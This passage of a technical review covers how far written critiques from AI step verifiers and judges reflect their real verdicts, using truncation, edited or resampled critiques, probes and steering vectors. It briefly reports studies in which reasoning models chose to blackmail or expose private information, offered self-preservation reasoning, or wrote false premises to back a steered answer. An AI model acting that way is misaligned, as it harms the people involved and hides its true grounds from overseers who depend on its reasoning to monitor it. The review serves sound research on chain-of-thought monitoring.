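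A cue at the first step could also affect the verdicts on all the later steps, because the label a verifier gives one step can influence the labels it gives the next ones. The researcher would have to prevent this, for instance by having the verifier judge each step in a fresh prompt. A second run without the cue would show how many verdicts change by chance.

### What a missing mention leaves open

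Even if all 27 critiques that don't mention the cue are real omissions, an incomplete critique can still have helped to produce the verdict.

*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* reports a test in which Qwen3-8B, a small open model, assigned patients to one of ten thyroid conditions. The researchers looked only at cases in which the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the right diagnosis without writing out its reasoning, so the reasoning was necessary and can't have been a justification for an answer the model already had. Even so, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct diagnoses, and a note that a doctor had queried the patient's thyroxine treatment influenced at least 24%. The reasoning almost never presented either as a factor.

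The researchers then checked whether these facts had acted separately from the reasoning. They kept reasoning that the model had written without one of the facts, and added the fact to the prompt only at the point where the model had settled on an answer. Adding it that late produced only about 7% of the usual effect for the patient's sex and 14% for the note about thyroxine. Both facts had therefore mostly worked by changing the reasoning, even though the reasoning didn't mention them as factors. The models were solvers, but the same logic applies to a verifier whose critique leaves out a reviewer's remark.

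*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) treats a low acknowledgment rate as a sign of unfaithful reasoning, but notes that a high rate doesn't guarantee that the rest of the reasoning contributed to the answer. For example, a verifier might write "the reviewer flagged this step, and the 3 has not been multiplied through". This critique acknowledges the cue, but the verdict might have come entirely from the reviewer's remark, with the objection about the 3 added to fill out the text. Testing whether the objection matters requires changing or removing it and checking whether the verdict changes.

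## Tests that cut short, edit or regenerate the critique

An experimenter can cut a verifier's critique short, edit it or have the verifier write a new one, and then compare the resulting label with the original.

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) devised four tests of this kind in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They ran the tests on a solver, a 175-billion-parameter model that answered multiple-choice questions after writing roughly four sentences of reasoning.

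- Truncation: cut the reasoning after each sentence in turn and ask for the answer at once. If the answer has stopped changing, the remaining sentences probably came after the decision.
- Inserted mistake: replace one sentence with a version that contains an error, let the model write on from there, and see whether its answer changes.
- Paraphrase: reword the opening of the reasoning and let the model finish. If accuracy falls, the exact wording may have carried information that a reader can't see.
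- Filler: replace all the reasoning with dots. If accuracy holds up, the model benefited from the extra computation and not from the words.

The results varied widely between tasks. On three sets of science questions, the full reasoning changed the model's answer less than 10% of the time. On AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, it did so more than 60% of the time. The tasks ranked in almost the same order when the test was to insert mistakes into the reasoning. Lanham and colleagues suggest that the model relied on the written reasoning when it couldn't answer well without it, since with no reasoning it got only 28% of the AQuA questions right, against 96% on the easiest science set. Paraphrasing the reasoning left accuracy about the same, and putting dots in its place didn't raise accuracy above the level with no reasoning.

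### The same tests on one step's critique

Suppose step 1 of a solution copies the equation 3(x − 2) = 12 and step 2 continues "so 3x − 2 = 12". The verifier accepts step 1 and writes about step 2: "The 3 has to multiply both terms in the bracket. That gives 3x − 6, not 3x − 2. The step is incorrect."

The experimenter changes only the critique of step 2 and keeps the problem, the solution, and the critique and label of step 1 fixed. If step 1 were regenerated too, the verifier might reject it, and the step label interference that Khalifa and colleagues observed could then turn step 2's label to "incorrect" whatever the new critique contained.

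For truncation, the experimenter keeps the first sentence and adds "The step is", the words ThinkPRM uses before every label. The label that the verifier gives next is the forced early verdict. To insert a mistake, the experimenter changes the second sentence to "That gives 3x − 2, which matches the step" and lets the verifier continue. For the paraphrase test, another model rewords the first sentence. For the filler test, a row of dots replaces the whole critique. After each test, the experimenter restores the original transcript before moving to step 3.

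Dots are a less neutral substitute than they were in 2023. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) found that filler between the question and the answer makes recent open-weight solvers more accurate. On a task that involved adding two facts, 50 counting tokens raised Kimi K2's accuracy from 27.3% to 35.6%. The type of filler also matters. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tested a large Qwen3 model and found that strings of Fibonacci numbers improved multiplication accuracy by 1.5 points, while lists of animals or colors cut accuracy to almost zero. No filler matched ordinary written reasoning.

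A filler test on a verifier should use several kinds of filler. If the verifier gives its original label after a row of dots, it may have worked out 3 × 2 silently while processing them, so the match shows only that it didn't need the critique's words.

### An example of a truncation curve

No one appears to have published a truncation curve for a generative step verifier, so this example uses invented numbers. A verifier judges 1,000 steps, and the experimenter forces a verdict after 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100% of each critique. The forced verdict matches the final one in 88, 90, 93, 97 and 100% of cases, respectively.

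Lanham and colleagues summarize such a curve by the area over it, which is the space between the curve and a flat line at 100%. An area of 0 means that cutting the text never changes the answer. Averaging neighboring points and giving each quarter of the critique equal weight,

area = 1 − 0.25 × (0.89 + 0.915 + 0.95 + 0.985) = 0.065.

That is close to the values of 0.05 and 0.07 that Lanham and colleagues found for two of their science datasets, where the reasoning hardly affected the answers. This suggests that the verifier had usually decided before it wrote anything.

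But suppose the verifier ends up accepting 850 of the 1,000 steps. A program that always answers "correct" without reading the step would match the final verdict 85% of the time, and the forced verdict at 0% does only three points better. This imbalance is realistic. ThinkPRM's training chains average about eight step labels each, and if each chain stops at the first incorrect step, at most about one label in eight is "incorrect".

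One correction measures how far the match rate has climbed from guesswork toward perfect agreement:

(0.88 − 0.85) / (1 − 0.85) = 0.20.

On this scale, the curve's values are 0.20, 0.33, 0.53, 0.80 and 1.00, and the area over it is 0.065 / 0.15 = 0.43. The same data now suggest that the verdict depends heavily on the critique. For comparison, Lanham and colleagues' highest uncorrected value was 0.44, on the algebra problems.

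It is more informative still to report rejected steps separately, because two very different verifiers can produce the same overall match rate. Here is one possible breakdown of the curve:

| Share of the critique kept | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area over the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 steps | 88% | 90% | 93% | 97% | 100% | 0.065 |
| 850 steps finally accepted | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% | 100% | 0.01 |
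| 150 steps finally rejected | 24% | 40% | 60% | 84% | 100% | 0.39 |

This verifier almost always starts from "correct" and arrives at most of its rejections while writing the critique. Another verifier could also match its final verdict on 880 of 1,000 steps with 0% of the critique, but with 760 matches on accepted steps and 120 on rejected ones. Before writing a critique, it would already reject 80% of the steps it ends up rejecting, so its critiques would be much more likely to be rationalizations.

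In the row for accepted steps, a forced "correct" might mean that the verifier has already recognized the step as sound, or that it says "correct" by default. To tell which, the experimenter can force a verdict at 0% on both "3x − 6 = 12" and "3x − 2 = 12". If the verdict changes with the step, the verifier has judged the step before writing. If both get "correct", the verdict is a default.

Correcting for a model's habits has a precedent in question answering. In *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024) repeated part of Lanham and colleagues' work on three families of open models. Their simpler measure of unfaithfulness was how often a model gives the same answer with and without reasoning. They divided this rate by how often the model, answering without reasoning, picks the same letter after the options are reordered, to discount agreement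 that comes from favoring one letter. Many of the high unfaithfulness scores of small, weak models then became low.

However, the corrected score correlated closely with accuracy (R² = 0.74, against 0.025 before the correction), which led Bentham and colleagues to doubt that it measures faithfulness at all. A model that can already answer a question correctly will give the same answer with or without the text. Similarly, a competent verifier that immediately detects a bad expansion will reach the same verdict with 0% of its critique as with all of it, even if the objection it then writes is the true reason for the rejection.

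### Labels forced before the critique begins

The 0% point has a further weakness, because the verifier would not normally give a label there. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) studied this in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, using judges that choose between two responses. Three Qwen3 judges began with something other than a verdict on 12% to 49% of pairs, compared with less than 3% for two other judges. When forced to give a verdict on those pairs, the judges mostly picked whichever response came first.

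Across 924 such pairs, the forced choice flipped 89.7% of the time when the two responses swapped places, compared with 47.5% for a verdict read after the judge had written its text. Forcing the choice changed the judges' accuracy by less than one point in seven of ten conditions, so checking accuracy alone would not reveal the distortion. Villuri and colleagues recommend reporting how often a judge gives its verdict first without being forced to.

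For a verifier whose format puts the critique first, that rate should be close to zero, so every forced verdict at 0% is of the unreliable kind. The verifier may habitually answer "correct", which would be its equivalent of choosing the first response. The paired test with a sound and a faulty step would expose this habit. The later points on the curve deserve more weight than the first.

### Verifiers that give the verdict first

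The closest evidence from a verifier comes from Gong and Chen (2026), in *Reading Decisions Before Spans*. They studied a 2-billion-parameter model that checks a whole response against evidence, such as a coding assistant's report against its execution log. The model returns a list of unsupported passages, each with a quotation and an error category. An empty list means that it found nothing wrong, so the model has flagged the response as soon as it starts the first entry, before it quotes any passage.

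Gong and Chen stopped the verifier at that point on 2,015 responses. Its F1 score, which combines the share of real errors caught with the share of alarms that were justified, was 83.43, compared with 83.41 when it wrote out the full list. Stopping early also cut the running time by about 85%.

This result has little bearing on a verifier that writes its critique first. The output format puts the alarm before the details, so the details can't have caused it, and the same model given the same text should produce the same alarm whether or not it then describes the error. The two scores differ mainly because of small numerical differences between ways of running the model, and because the official scoring cancels two alarms whose quotations it can't locate. The study does show that a verifier can detect many errors without first writing about them.

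The short and full runs also give a measure of noise, because they disagreed on eight of the 2,015 responses even though the task was the same. When an experimenter truncates critiques, a few labels will probably change for similar reasons.

*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) compared judges that write the critique before the verdict with judges that write it afterward. The critique agreed with the verdict more often when it came afterward, in seven of eight settings, because the judge fitted the text to a verdict it had already written. Ranking judges by how well their critiques match their verdicts would therefore favor the ones whose critiques explain least.

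Devasier (2026), in *Reasoning or Rationalization?*, tested LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model. Ordinary language models write from left to right, but a diffusion model starts from a blank passage and can fill in words at any position, so it can settle a verdict before or after the justification, wherever each appears in the text. Devasier gave LLaDA 500 real-world claims with evidence and asked for a verdict and a short justification. It settled the verdict within the first few steps, even when the prompt asked for the justification first.

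Devasier then prevented the model from filling in the verdict until it had written a set share of the justification. Accuracy was 86.2% with no delay and 86.6% with a 25% delay, then fell to 79.2% at 50%, 73.8% at 75% and 71.9% at 90%. The model often had the right verdict early and dropped it as errors accumulated in its justification.

In another test, Devasier fixed the verdict to a wrong answer and had the model write a justification to go with it. In 56% of cases the justification departed from the evidence, usually through faulty logic and sometimes through invented facts. In the other 44%, it contradicted the verdict and supported the right answer. When the model had to choose a verdict from these same justifications, with words that gave the verdict away (such as "true") hidden, its accuracy fell to 57.3%, compared with 97.1% for justifications written by people.

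So LLaDA usually reaches its verdict early, but the justification can still change it. The evidence in the prompt also affected the verdict, since accuracy would have been around 44% if the verdict had simply followed the faulty justifications. These results come from one model with justifications of about 48 tokens, and Devasier cautions that they may not carry over to problems that require strict multi-step deduction, which include checking algebra.

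### When a solver's answer stops changing

Researchers have mostly run the truncation test on ordinary models as they solve problems. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) cut off the reasoning after each sentence, marked it as finished, and asked for the answer. On average across four kinds of task, Qwen3-4B changed its answer in only 32% of queries, and it wrote about 760 more tokens after its last change.

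The results varied widely around the average. Qwen3-4B never changed its choice in 97.7% of cases when selecting a software tool, 58.6% of multiple-choice questions, and 19.4% of math problems with numeric answers. Some of this spread is due to chance, because a model can guess its eventual answer from four options by luck but can almost never guess a number that way. A step verifier chooses between two labels, so chance agreement would be higher than in any of these tasks, although checking algebra most resembles the numeric problems.

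Datta and colleagues also found that forced answers flicker. A model may switch from option C to option B for one sentence and then return to C. On the multiple-choice and numeric tasks, this happened about three times in each piece of reasoning. They counted a change only if it lasted for several sentences in a row. For a verifier, suppose the forced verdicts after successive sentences are

correct, incorrect, correct, correct, incorrect, incorrect, incorrect.

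This sequence has three switches, but only one remains if a new verdict has to hold for two readings. A single stray "incorrect" always produces two switches because, with only two labels, the verdict can only change back to "correct".

The text after the last change isn't necessarily a rationalization, despite the paper's title. If a verifier identifies the error in the third sentence of its critique and spends the next three confirming that 3 × 2 = 6, the check doesn't change the verdict, but it could have if the verifier's first calculation had been wrong.

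Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, point out that cutting at a fixed number of tokens distorts results, because easy problems finish early and only hard ones remain at long lengths. For one small solver, accuracy among the pieces of reasoning still running fell by 8.3 points between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. When the same pieces were followed over time, their accuracy rose by 8.5 points, but losing the easy problems lowered the average by 16.8 points.

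Critiques also vary in length, and the long ones probably concern harder steps. Cutting at a percentage of each critique keeps every step in the curve, but a quarter of a two-sentence critique is hardly comparable to a quarter of a long one. Lanham and colleagues sensibly computed the area separately for each length and then averaged the results.

### When the verifier doesn't stop

A model may continue reasoning after researchers try to cut its reasoning short. Many reasoning models write their reasoning in a separate section that ends with a special marker, and researchers usually truncate it by inserting that marker early. Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Spurious CoT Termination*, found that some solvers then keep reasoning in the answer section and produce the marker again when they finish.

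How often this happens depends on the model. Across five benchmarks and two ways of choosing where to stop, it happened in 23% to 34% of cases with QwQ-32B and 16% to 28% with a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, but in under 3% with Qwen3-14B. Khalifa and colleagues tried the first two of these families as verifiers. On one mathematics benchmark, it never happened when the DeepSeek model ended its reasoning by itself, but it happened in about 40% of cases when the cut removed over 90% of the reasoning. The problem is therefore greatest at the left end of a truncation curve, where evidence of an early verdict would appear.

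Koh and colleagues reduced the model's reasoning after the cut by making it pay more attention to the inserted marker. On the 99 mathematics problems where the model had continued reasoning, accuracy fell from 91.9% to 79.8%. Some answers that seemed to come from the truncated reasoning had evidently come from reasoning after the cut. In a truncation test on a verifier, such answers would be mistaken for early verdicts.

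Supplying the words "The step is" and reading the next token keeps the verifier from writing any more before its verdict. It also forces a label where the verifier would not have given one, which is the problem Villuri and colleagues found. An experimenter can run the test with and without the supplied words and trust the results that agree.

### Pasted-in sentences and regenerated ones

The effect of an edit can depend on when the verdict is read. Zhou, Rong and Lin took 90 points at which a small solver had the right answer and inserted a sentence that reported an error and gave a wrong answer. When the solver had to answer immediately, it was right in 32.2% of cases and repeated the inserted answer in 64.4%. When it could keep reasoning, it finished with the right answer in 93.6% of cases, almost the same as without the inserted sentence (94.4%).

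Both readings are accurate, but they answer different questions. Forcing a label right after an edited critique shows whether the label follows the words just before it. Letting the verifier finish the edited critique shows whether it would leave the error uncorrected. A researcher would conclude from the forced label alone that this solver depends heavily on its text, and from the final answer alone that it does not.

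*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) removed steps from the reasoning of 16 leading models on sentiment and mathematics tasks. Removing a step changed the answer in fewer than 18% of cases for general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, but in 54% for Gemini 2.5 Pro on school mathematics. The paper describes the general-purpose models' reasoning as decorative, but the answer can also stay the same because another step repeats the content of the one removed.

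Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Thought Branches* that such edits are a poor guide to influence because the model would not have written the altered text itself. They studied reasoning models in scenarios where the model could blackmail someone or expose private information. They inserted sentences that expressed doubt or raised ethical concerns, some handwritten and others taken from different runs or different models, and these had almost no effect on the decision. When they instead regenerated the text from the same point many times and kept the versions in which the model itself wrote such a sentence, the effects were much larger, and for some kinds of sentence the blackmail or exposure disappeared entirely.

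Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, by contrast, concluded that editing the text overstated the importance of intermediate results in lookup puzzles. Edits can overstate or understate how much a piece of text matters, because a model may copy a changed number into the next line of a puzzle without checking it, or ignore a sentence that doesn't fit the rest of its reasoning.

To resample a critique, the experimenter keeps everything before the critique of step 2 and has the verifier write that critique 100 times. In an invented example, 90 versions object to the missing multiplication, and 89 of these reject the step. Of the other 10, only 2 reject it. All 100 versions start from the same text and so from the same internal state. If that state had already fixed the verdict, the 10 versions without the objection would mostly reject the step too, with some other complaint. Since they mostly accept it,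 the objection, or something that regularly comes with it, affects the verdict.

A regenerated critique that starts without the objection may still raise it later. Macar and colleagues regenerate the text whenever the removed idea reappears, and they call the number of attempts needed to keep it out the sentence's resilience. In the blackmail scenarios, statements about self-preservation vanished after one to four attempts, and their absence barely changed the decision, so they looked more like rationalizations than causes. Plans for the blackmail were harder to remove, and removing them had a larger effect. If a verifier objects to the missing multiplication in almost every version, an experimenter might need thousands of samples to get a few critiques that omit the objection.

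Macar and colleagues also combined truncation with the planted cues of the previous section. They took reasoning a solver had written under the influence of a hint, deleted the hint, and let the solver continue from each successive sentence, 100 times per sentence. In most of the 40 problems, the share of answers that followed the hint rose gradually rather than jumping at a single sentence. The same procedure, applied to a critique written after a reviewer's remark, would show whether the remark affected the verdict through the critique, and roughly where. If the verdict returned to normal once the remark was deleted, however much of the critique remained, the remark had affected the verdict directly, not through the critique.

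### Testing coherence and influence separately

An edited critique can leave a verifier's text and label in open conflict. Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, treat this as a separate failure. Their benchmark contains 7,186 problems, each with a plausible but flawed piece of reasoning that leads to a wrong answer. The researchers place the flawed reasoning at the start of a solver's own reasoning and let it continue. They then apply two criteria:

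- Stance consistency: the reasoning, any explanation and the final answer all support the same conclusion, or the text identifies what was wrong before it changes sides.
- Causal influence: after the insertion, the conclusion of the reasoning or the final answer differs from the original run.

An output counts as faithful only if the original and altered runs are both consistent and the insertion had an influence. Han and colleagues include a case only if the inserted reasoning opposes the solver's original conclusion. Otherwise, an unchanged answer could just mean that the solver agreed with the insertion.

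Across 12 open models, 49.7% of the outputs were unfaithful, mostly because they were inconsistent. Unfaithful outputs were most common in mathematics and code, and less common in legal decisions and the review of scientific papers. Paper review is the task most like judging, because the model decides whether a paper is acceptable, but a step verifier for algebra works in mathematics, one of the domains with the most failures.

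The criterion of influence would wrongly classify some good verifiers as unfaithful. Suppose the experimenter inserts "3 times x − 2 is 3x − 2, so the step is fine" into the critique of the faulty step. A verifier that accepts the step passes the test, since its text and label agree and both have changed. A verifier that writes "wait, the 3 must multiply the 2 as well" and rejects the step is behaving well, but it fails the test because its verdict hasn't changed. A third verifier might leave the inserted sentence unchallenged and still answer "incorrect". Only in this last case does the label come from something other than the written text.

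Contradictions also occur without any editing. Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, tested judges that check claims against evidence and can answer that the evidence conflicts. In one condition, each judge listed the evidence for and against the claim before giving a verdict. Among the cases where the benchmark's answer was "conflicting" but the judge chose one side, GPT-5.6 Terra had listed evidence for the other side in 18 of 27, and Claude Sonnet 5 in 23 of 33. A judge may weigh evidence and find one side stronger, but these judges had been instructed not to reduce a conflict to a single side.

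### Why the label's probability comes too late

ThinkPRM's scores cluster near 0 and 1, and the probability of a judge's verdict can be just as extreme. Xu measured this probability for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight judge, to see whether "conflicting" had been a close second when the judge chose a side. The judge had to fill in a reasoning field and then a verdict field. Across 279 responses, the median probability of the chosen verdict was 1.000, and the lowest was 0.99998. "Conflicting" was not among the 20 most likely tokens in any of the 57 responses where the judge wrongly took a side.

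Xu concludes that the verdict token only copies a decision that the prose has already stated. The same applies to a step verifier. Once the critique reads "That gives 3x − 6, not 3x − 2", the word after "The step is" is almost certain to be "incorrect", whether the verifier rejected the step on sight or found the error one sentence earlier.

The probability of "incorrect" becomes informative when it is measured earlier, as part of a truncation curve. Suppose it is 0.10 before the critique, 0.30 after the first sentence, 0.45 after the second and 0.999 after the third. The forced labels would be "correct" three times and then "incorrect", which looks like a sudden decision, but the probability rises with each sentence.

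Early readings also need care. In another attempt, Xu had the judge answer with a single letter so that the verdict would come first, but the judge didn't always start with the letter. The main competitors to the chosen letter were punctuation marks and fragments of words, and the other verdict letters had probabilities below one in ten billion. An experimenter can avoid part of this problem by comparing only the probabilities of "correct" and "incorrect" with each other, provided that both are large enough to be meaningful at that point in the text.

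## Measurements and changes of a verifier's internal state

Forcing an early label makes a verifier do something it wouldn't normally do at that point. Researchers can avoid this by using the activations the network computes there anyway. A probe uses those activations to predict, for example, the coming verdict. Steering changes the activations while the model runs to test whether the verdict changes too.

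### One probe and one steering vector

Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026), in *Will the Judge Flip?*, trained probes on four small judges that compare two responses. The prompt asked for brief reasoning, a confidence score from 0 to 100, and then a one-token verdict. The researchers recorded the activations just before the verdict token and trained a probe to predict whether the judge would switch its preference if the two responses changed places. The probe computes

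p = σ( w · h + b ),

where h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights of the same length, w · h is the sum of the products of matching entries, and b is a constant. Training adjusts w and b until p is close to 1 for pairs on which the judge switches and close to 0 for the rest.

On new pairs, the probe's AUC ranged from 0.62 for Llama-3.1-8B to 0.85 for Qwen3-8B. The AUC was 0.06 to 0.11 lower, depending on the judge, for a second predictor that combined the judge's stated confidence, its scores for the two verdict labels, the lengths of the responses and the choice itself. The activations therefore contained information about the judge's instability that the second predictor lacked. But the researchers measured the activations after the judge had written its reasoning, so the result can't show whether a leaning existed beforehand. Shaik and colleagues also stress that a successful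 prediction doesn't show that the judge uses the information.

Steering tests whether changing a model's activations changes its output. Esakkiraja and colleagues built a steering vector for Qwen3-4B from its activations just before the reasoning begins. They averaged these activations over cases where the model went on to call a tool and over cases where it didn't, then took the difference between the two averages. When asked to "play baby Shark" with only a tool that sets the volume, the model normally reasons that the tool can't play a song and tells the user so. When the researchers added 12 times the steering vector to its activations, the model wrote "So the correct action is to set the volume to 100" and called the tool. Vectors of similar size from an unrelated true-or-false task never changed a tool decision, so the result depended on the vector's direction.

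### The blank line before a critique

Zhou and colleagues used both tools on generative step verifiers. They started with Qwen3-8B's mistakes on ProcessBench, a collection of math solutions in which human annotators marked the first wrong step. When the verifier missed an error, its critique tended to repeat the faulty calculation instead of redoing it. When it rejected a sound step, it tended to treat an issue of wording or style as a reasoning error.

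One solution simplifies (x − 16 + 100) − 25 to x + 44. The correct result is x + 59. The verifier wrote x + 69 − 25 = x + 44 and concluded that there was no error. The 69 should be 84, but 69 is the number needed to reach 44. In another case, the verifier agreed that a result was correct but rejected the step for using the decimal 2.8284 in place of √8.

Because of these mistakes, Zhou and colleagues hypothesized that the activations at the blank line before a critique already encode whether the verifier leans toward accepting or rejecting that step.

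### Building the steering vector

To find the leaning, the researchers took 500 faulty solutions from ActPRM, a large dataset with automatic step labels, and had the verifier check each solution 16 times with some randomness in its choice of words. They kept a solution only if at least one of the 16 verification chains accepted every step and at least one correctly identified the first error. This gave them opposite verdicts on the same step of the same solution. They located the critique of the faulty step by its paragraph number and by words such as "correct" or "issue", and recorded the activations at the blank line before it. The strictness vector is

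d_strict = (average before true rejections) − (average before false acceptances).

A second vector, computed from 500 fully correct solutions, pushes the verifier toward leniency. It is the verifier's average internal state before true acceptances minus its average before false rejections.

During a new check, the researchers change the activations h at one layer to

h′ = ‖h‖ · (h + α d) / ‖h + α d‖,

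where d is one of the two vectors, α sets the strength, and ‖h‖ is the length of h, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The fraction has length 1, so multiplying by ‖h‖ gives the new state the same length as the old one.

This example uses invented states with two entries instead of thousands. Suppose the average state is (3, 4) before true rejections and (1, 4) before false acceptances, so that d_strict = (2, 0). A verifier about to miss an error has h = (0, 5), which has length 5. With α = 1.5, the sum h + αd is (3, 5), and rescaling it to length 5 gives h′ = (2.57, 4.29). The first entry, which separates rejections from acceptances, has risen from 0 to 2.57.

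### How steering changed the verdicts

Zhou and colleagues tested the vectors on one of ProcessBench's four subsets. They tried every fourth layer of Qwen3-8B's 36 layers at five strengths. At the best setting, the strictness vector made the verifier pass 33.3% fewer faulty solutions as fully correct. The leniency vector made it reject 56.5% fewer correct solutions. The effect grew smoothly with strength and was greatest near layer 22.

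Both figures are the best results from dozens of settings tested on the same problems, so the effects would probably be smaller on new problems. Even at the best setting, the verifier missed two thirds as many errors as before.

Steering changed the critiques as well as the verdicts. With the strictness vector, the verifier simplified the bandage expression to x + 84 − 25 = x + 59 and pointed out that −16 + 100 is 84, not 69. When checking another solution before steering, it had repeated an expansion that ended in a⁴ − 152a² + 196 = 0. After steering, it did the expansion itself and got a middle term of −197a². With the leniency vector, it read a rectangle's dimensions from the labels in a diagram and accepted a step that it had rejected before steering because the diagram seemed ambiguous.

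Applying the strictness vector to every solution makes the verifier reject more correct solutions too. The full method, VerifySteer, instead chooses a direction for each solution. A small neural-network probe uses the verifier's activations over the prompt, which contains the problem and the solution, to estimate the probability that the solution is correct. For Qwen3-8B, VerifySteer applies the strictness vector when the estimate is 0.5 or less and the leniency vector when it is 0.7 or more. It also skips any blank line where the activations already point far enough in the chosen direction.

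The researchers measured performance with

F1 = 2 · TPR · TNR / (TPR + TNR),

where TPR is the share of correct solutions that the verifier accepts in full and TNR is the share of faulty solutions in which it finds the first wrong step. The table compares VerifySteer with careful prompting alone. Hard2Verify contains problems from recent mathematics competitions, and FARE-20B is a model that its developers fine-tuned to evaluate answers.

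| Verifier | Benchmark | F1, prompt alone | F1, VerifySteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | ProcessBench | 25.1 | 29.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | ProcessBench | 69.9 | 72.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, with long reasoning | Hard2Verify | 29.1 | 33.4 |
| FARE-20B | Hard2Verify | 41.5 | 51.1 |

These gains are useful in practice, but they are not evidence of early commitment. The probe predicts whether the solution is correct, not which verdict the verifier will give. Steering by the probe helps only where the verifier would otherwise have given the wrong verdict, so the gains show that the verifier's activations contain information about correctness that its verdicts don't reflect. If the probe had detected only an already determined verdict, steering by it would have confirmed that verdict instead of improving it.

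### Does an early leaning make the critique a rationalization?

The steering results show that activations at the blank lines can influence the verdict. This fits the suspicion that the critique only justifies the verdict, but the influence may still pass through the critique. The steered critique of the bandage step contains a correct calculation that the original lacked, which is a good reason to reject the step. The change in activations may have led the verifier to do the calculation, which may then have led it to reject the step. In the earlier notation, this is the path h → c → v, which is also the path when a critique explains the verdict.

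Two further runs would test whether steering changes the verdict through the critique or by another path. In the first, the experimenter would steer the verifier but make it keep its original critique, which includes x + 69 − 25 = x + 44. If the verifier then rejected the step, steering must have affected the verdict by a path other than the critique's text. In the second, the experimenter would give the steered critique to an unsteered verifier. A rejection would show that the text alone is enough to change the verdict. Zhou and colleagues report neither run.

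It is also uncertain whether the strictness vector represents a tendency to reject or a readiness to check carefully. A verifier that recalculated the earlier steps would probably recalculate the faulty one too, and the average internal state before true rejections would reflect this habit. In that case, the vector would produce better critiques, and the rejections would follow from them.

When the researchers applied the strictness vector to every solution, however, the verifier accepted far fewer of the correct ones. Careful checking alone shouldn't have that effect, so the vector probably also pushes the verifier toward rejection regardless of what the step says. A mixture of the two effects would match the mixed history described at the start.

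The researchers built the strictness vector only from solutions that had received both verdicts from the same verifier under the same prompt, so the input alone did not fix the verdict. The chains diverged because sampling produced different words. In both groups the verifier had accepted every step before the faulty one, so earlier labels can't explain the difference, but the wording of its earlier critiques could. The leaning at a blank line may therefore come partly from checks the verifier has already written. The procedure also leaves out solutions on which all 16 chains agreed, where the input is most likely to have fixed the verdict.

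The researchers steered at every blank line the verifier wrote, including those after the critique of the faulty step, so part of the effect could have come from a later blank line, such as one just before the final answer. Steering only at the blank line before that critique would test the hypothesis more directly. The researchers don't report a control with a random direction, but general disruption is unlikely to explain the effect because the two vectors had opposite effects and the steered critiques remained coherent.

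### Decodable, influential and used

Even a cleaner experiment would leave open whether the verifier relies on the leaning when nobody steers it. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, separate three claims that are easy to run together:

- Decodable: a probe can predict something from the activations.
- Causally influential: changing the activations changes the verdict.
- Actually used: the judge relied on that information to form its own verdict.

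Their experiments support the first two claims, and they state that they have not shown the third.

For the first claim, the researchers used LLMBar, a benchmark designed so that the worse answer looks better. The verdicts of 50 judges matched human labels 45.6% of the time, which is worse than guessing. A probe trained on the same judges' activations matched them 84.6% of the time. Some of that gap came from surface features such as length, because the shorter answer is usually better on this benchmark. After the researchers removed the influence of nine such features, the probe still matched the labels 68.6% of the time, compared with 50.7% when they shuffled the labels. The judges' activations therefore contained information about quality that their verdicts didn't reflect, much as in the VerifySteer results.

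For the second claim, the researchers ran each judge on a pair of answers in both orders and copied activations from one run into the other at ten depths in the network, on a scale from 0 (the first layer) to 1 (the last). The median depth at which the copy first flipped the verdict was 0.58, but they couldn't read the verdict directly from the activations until 0.91. In 34 of 39 judges, the flip came at an earlier layer than the readable verdict. How early a judge's verdict could be flipped was almost uncorrelated with how much a probe improved on that verdict (0.06), so the first two claims concern separate properties.

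"Earlier" here means at an earlier layer of the network, not earlier in the judge's text. A network processes each token through its layers in order, and all these measurements come from the one position where the judge gives its verdict. A depth of 0.58 is therefore partway through the computation of a single token, and it can't show that a verdict came before a critique. Mukherjee and Sitaram describe judges that return a preference or a score, and they don't describe a critique written first. One table lists "CoT pre-commit" (CoT is short for chain of thought) at about 0.80, but the paper doesn't explain how they measured it.

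Layer 22 of Qwen3-8B's 36 layers is a depth of about 0.61, close to the 0.58 found for judges that compare two answers. The match probably means little, because a step verifier assesses one thing at a time, and when a judge scored a single answer against a set of criteria, the verdict formed at a depth of 0.9 to 1.0. Whatever the layer, the strictness study is relevant to early commitment because its vector comes from a blank line before the critique.

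By this standard, the strictness signal is decodable and influential. Zhou and colleagues trained a classifier for each layer to distinguish the blank lines before true rejections from those before false acceptances, and used the classifiers' accuracy to narrow down the layers to steer. Evidence that the verifier uses the signal would have to come from natural states instead of an added vector. An experimenter could copy the activations at one blank line from a chain that accepted the faulty step into a chain that rejected it. Both states occur when the verifier runs normally, so a change of verdict would be much better evidence that ordinary variation in the leaning affects the verdict.

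### Reasons written after the answer has changed

Two groups have steered solvers and then read what the solvers wrote. Cox and colleagues, whose probes predicted answers before the reasoning began, also used the probe directions for steering. Those probes were almost perfect on the history task described earlier, but on a logic task, where written reasoning raised accuracy most, their AUC was only 0.69 to 0.88. Adding the probe direction often reversed a correct answer, and did so more often than adding an orthogonal control vector of the same length. The control vector's flip rate levelled off near 50%, about what one would expect from a model so badly disrupted that it guesses between two options.

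When steering made an answer wrong, the written reasoning sometimes changed to support it. Asked whether a sentence about the footballer Lionel Messi was plausible, a steered model wrote that Messi is a basketball player and gave the wrong answer. The researchers call this confabulation, meaning that the conclusion follows from a false premise. In other cases, the reasoning remained true but the answer contradicted it. One model restated that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stand, then rejected the statement that limes were the cheapest.

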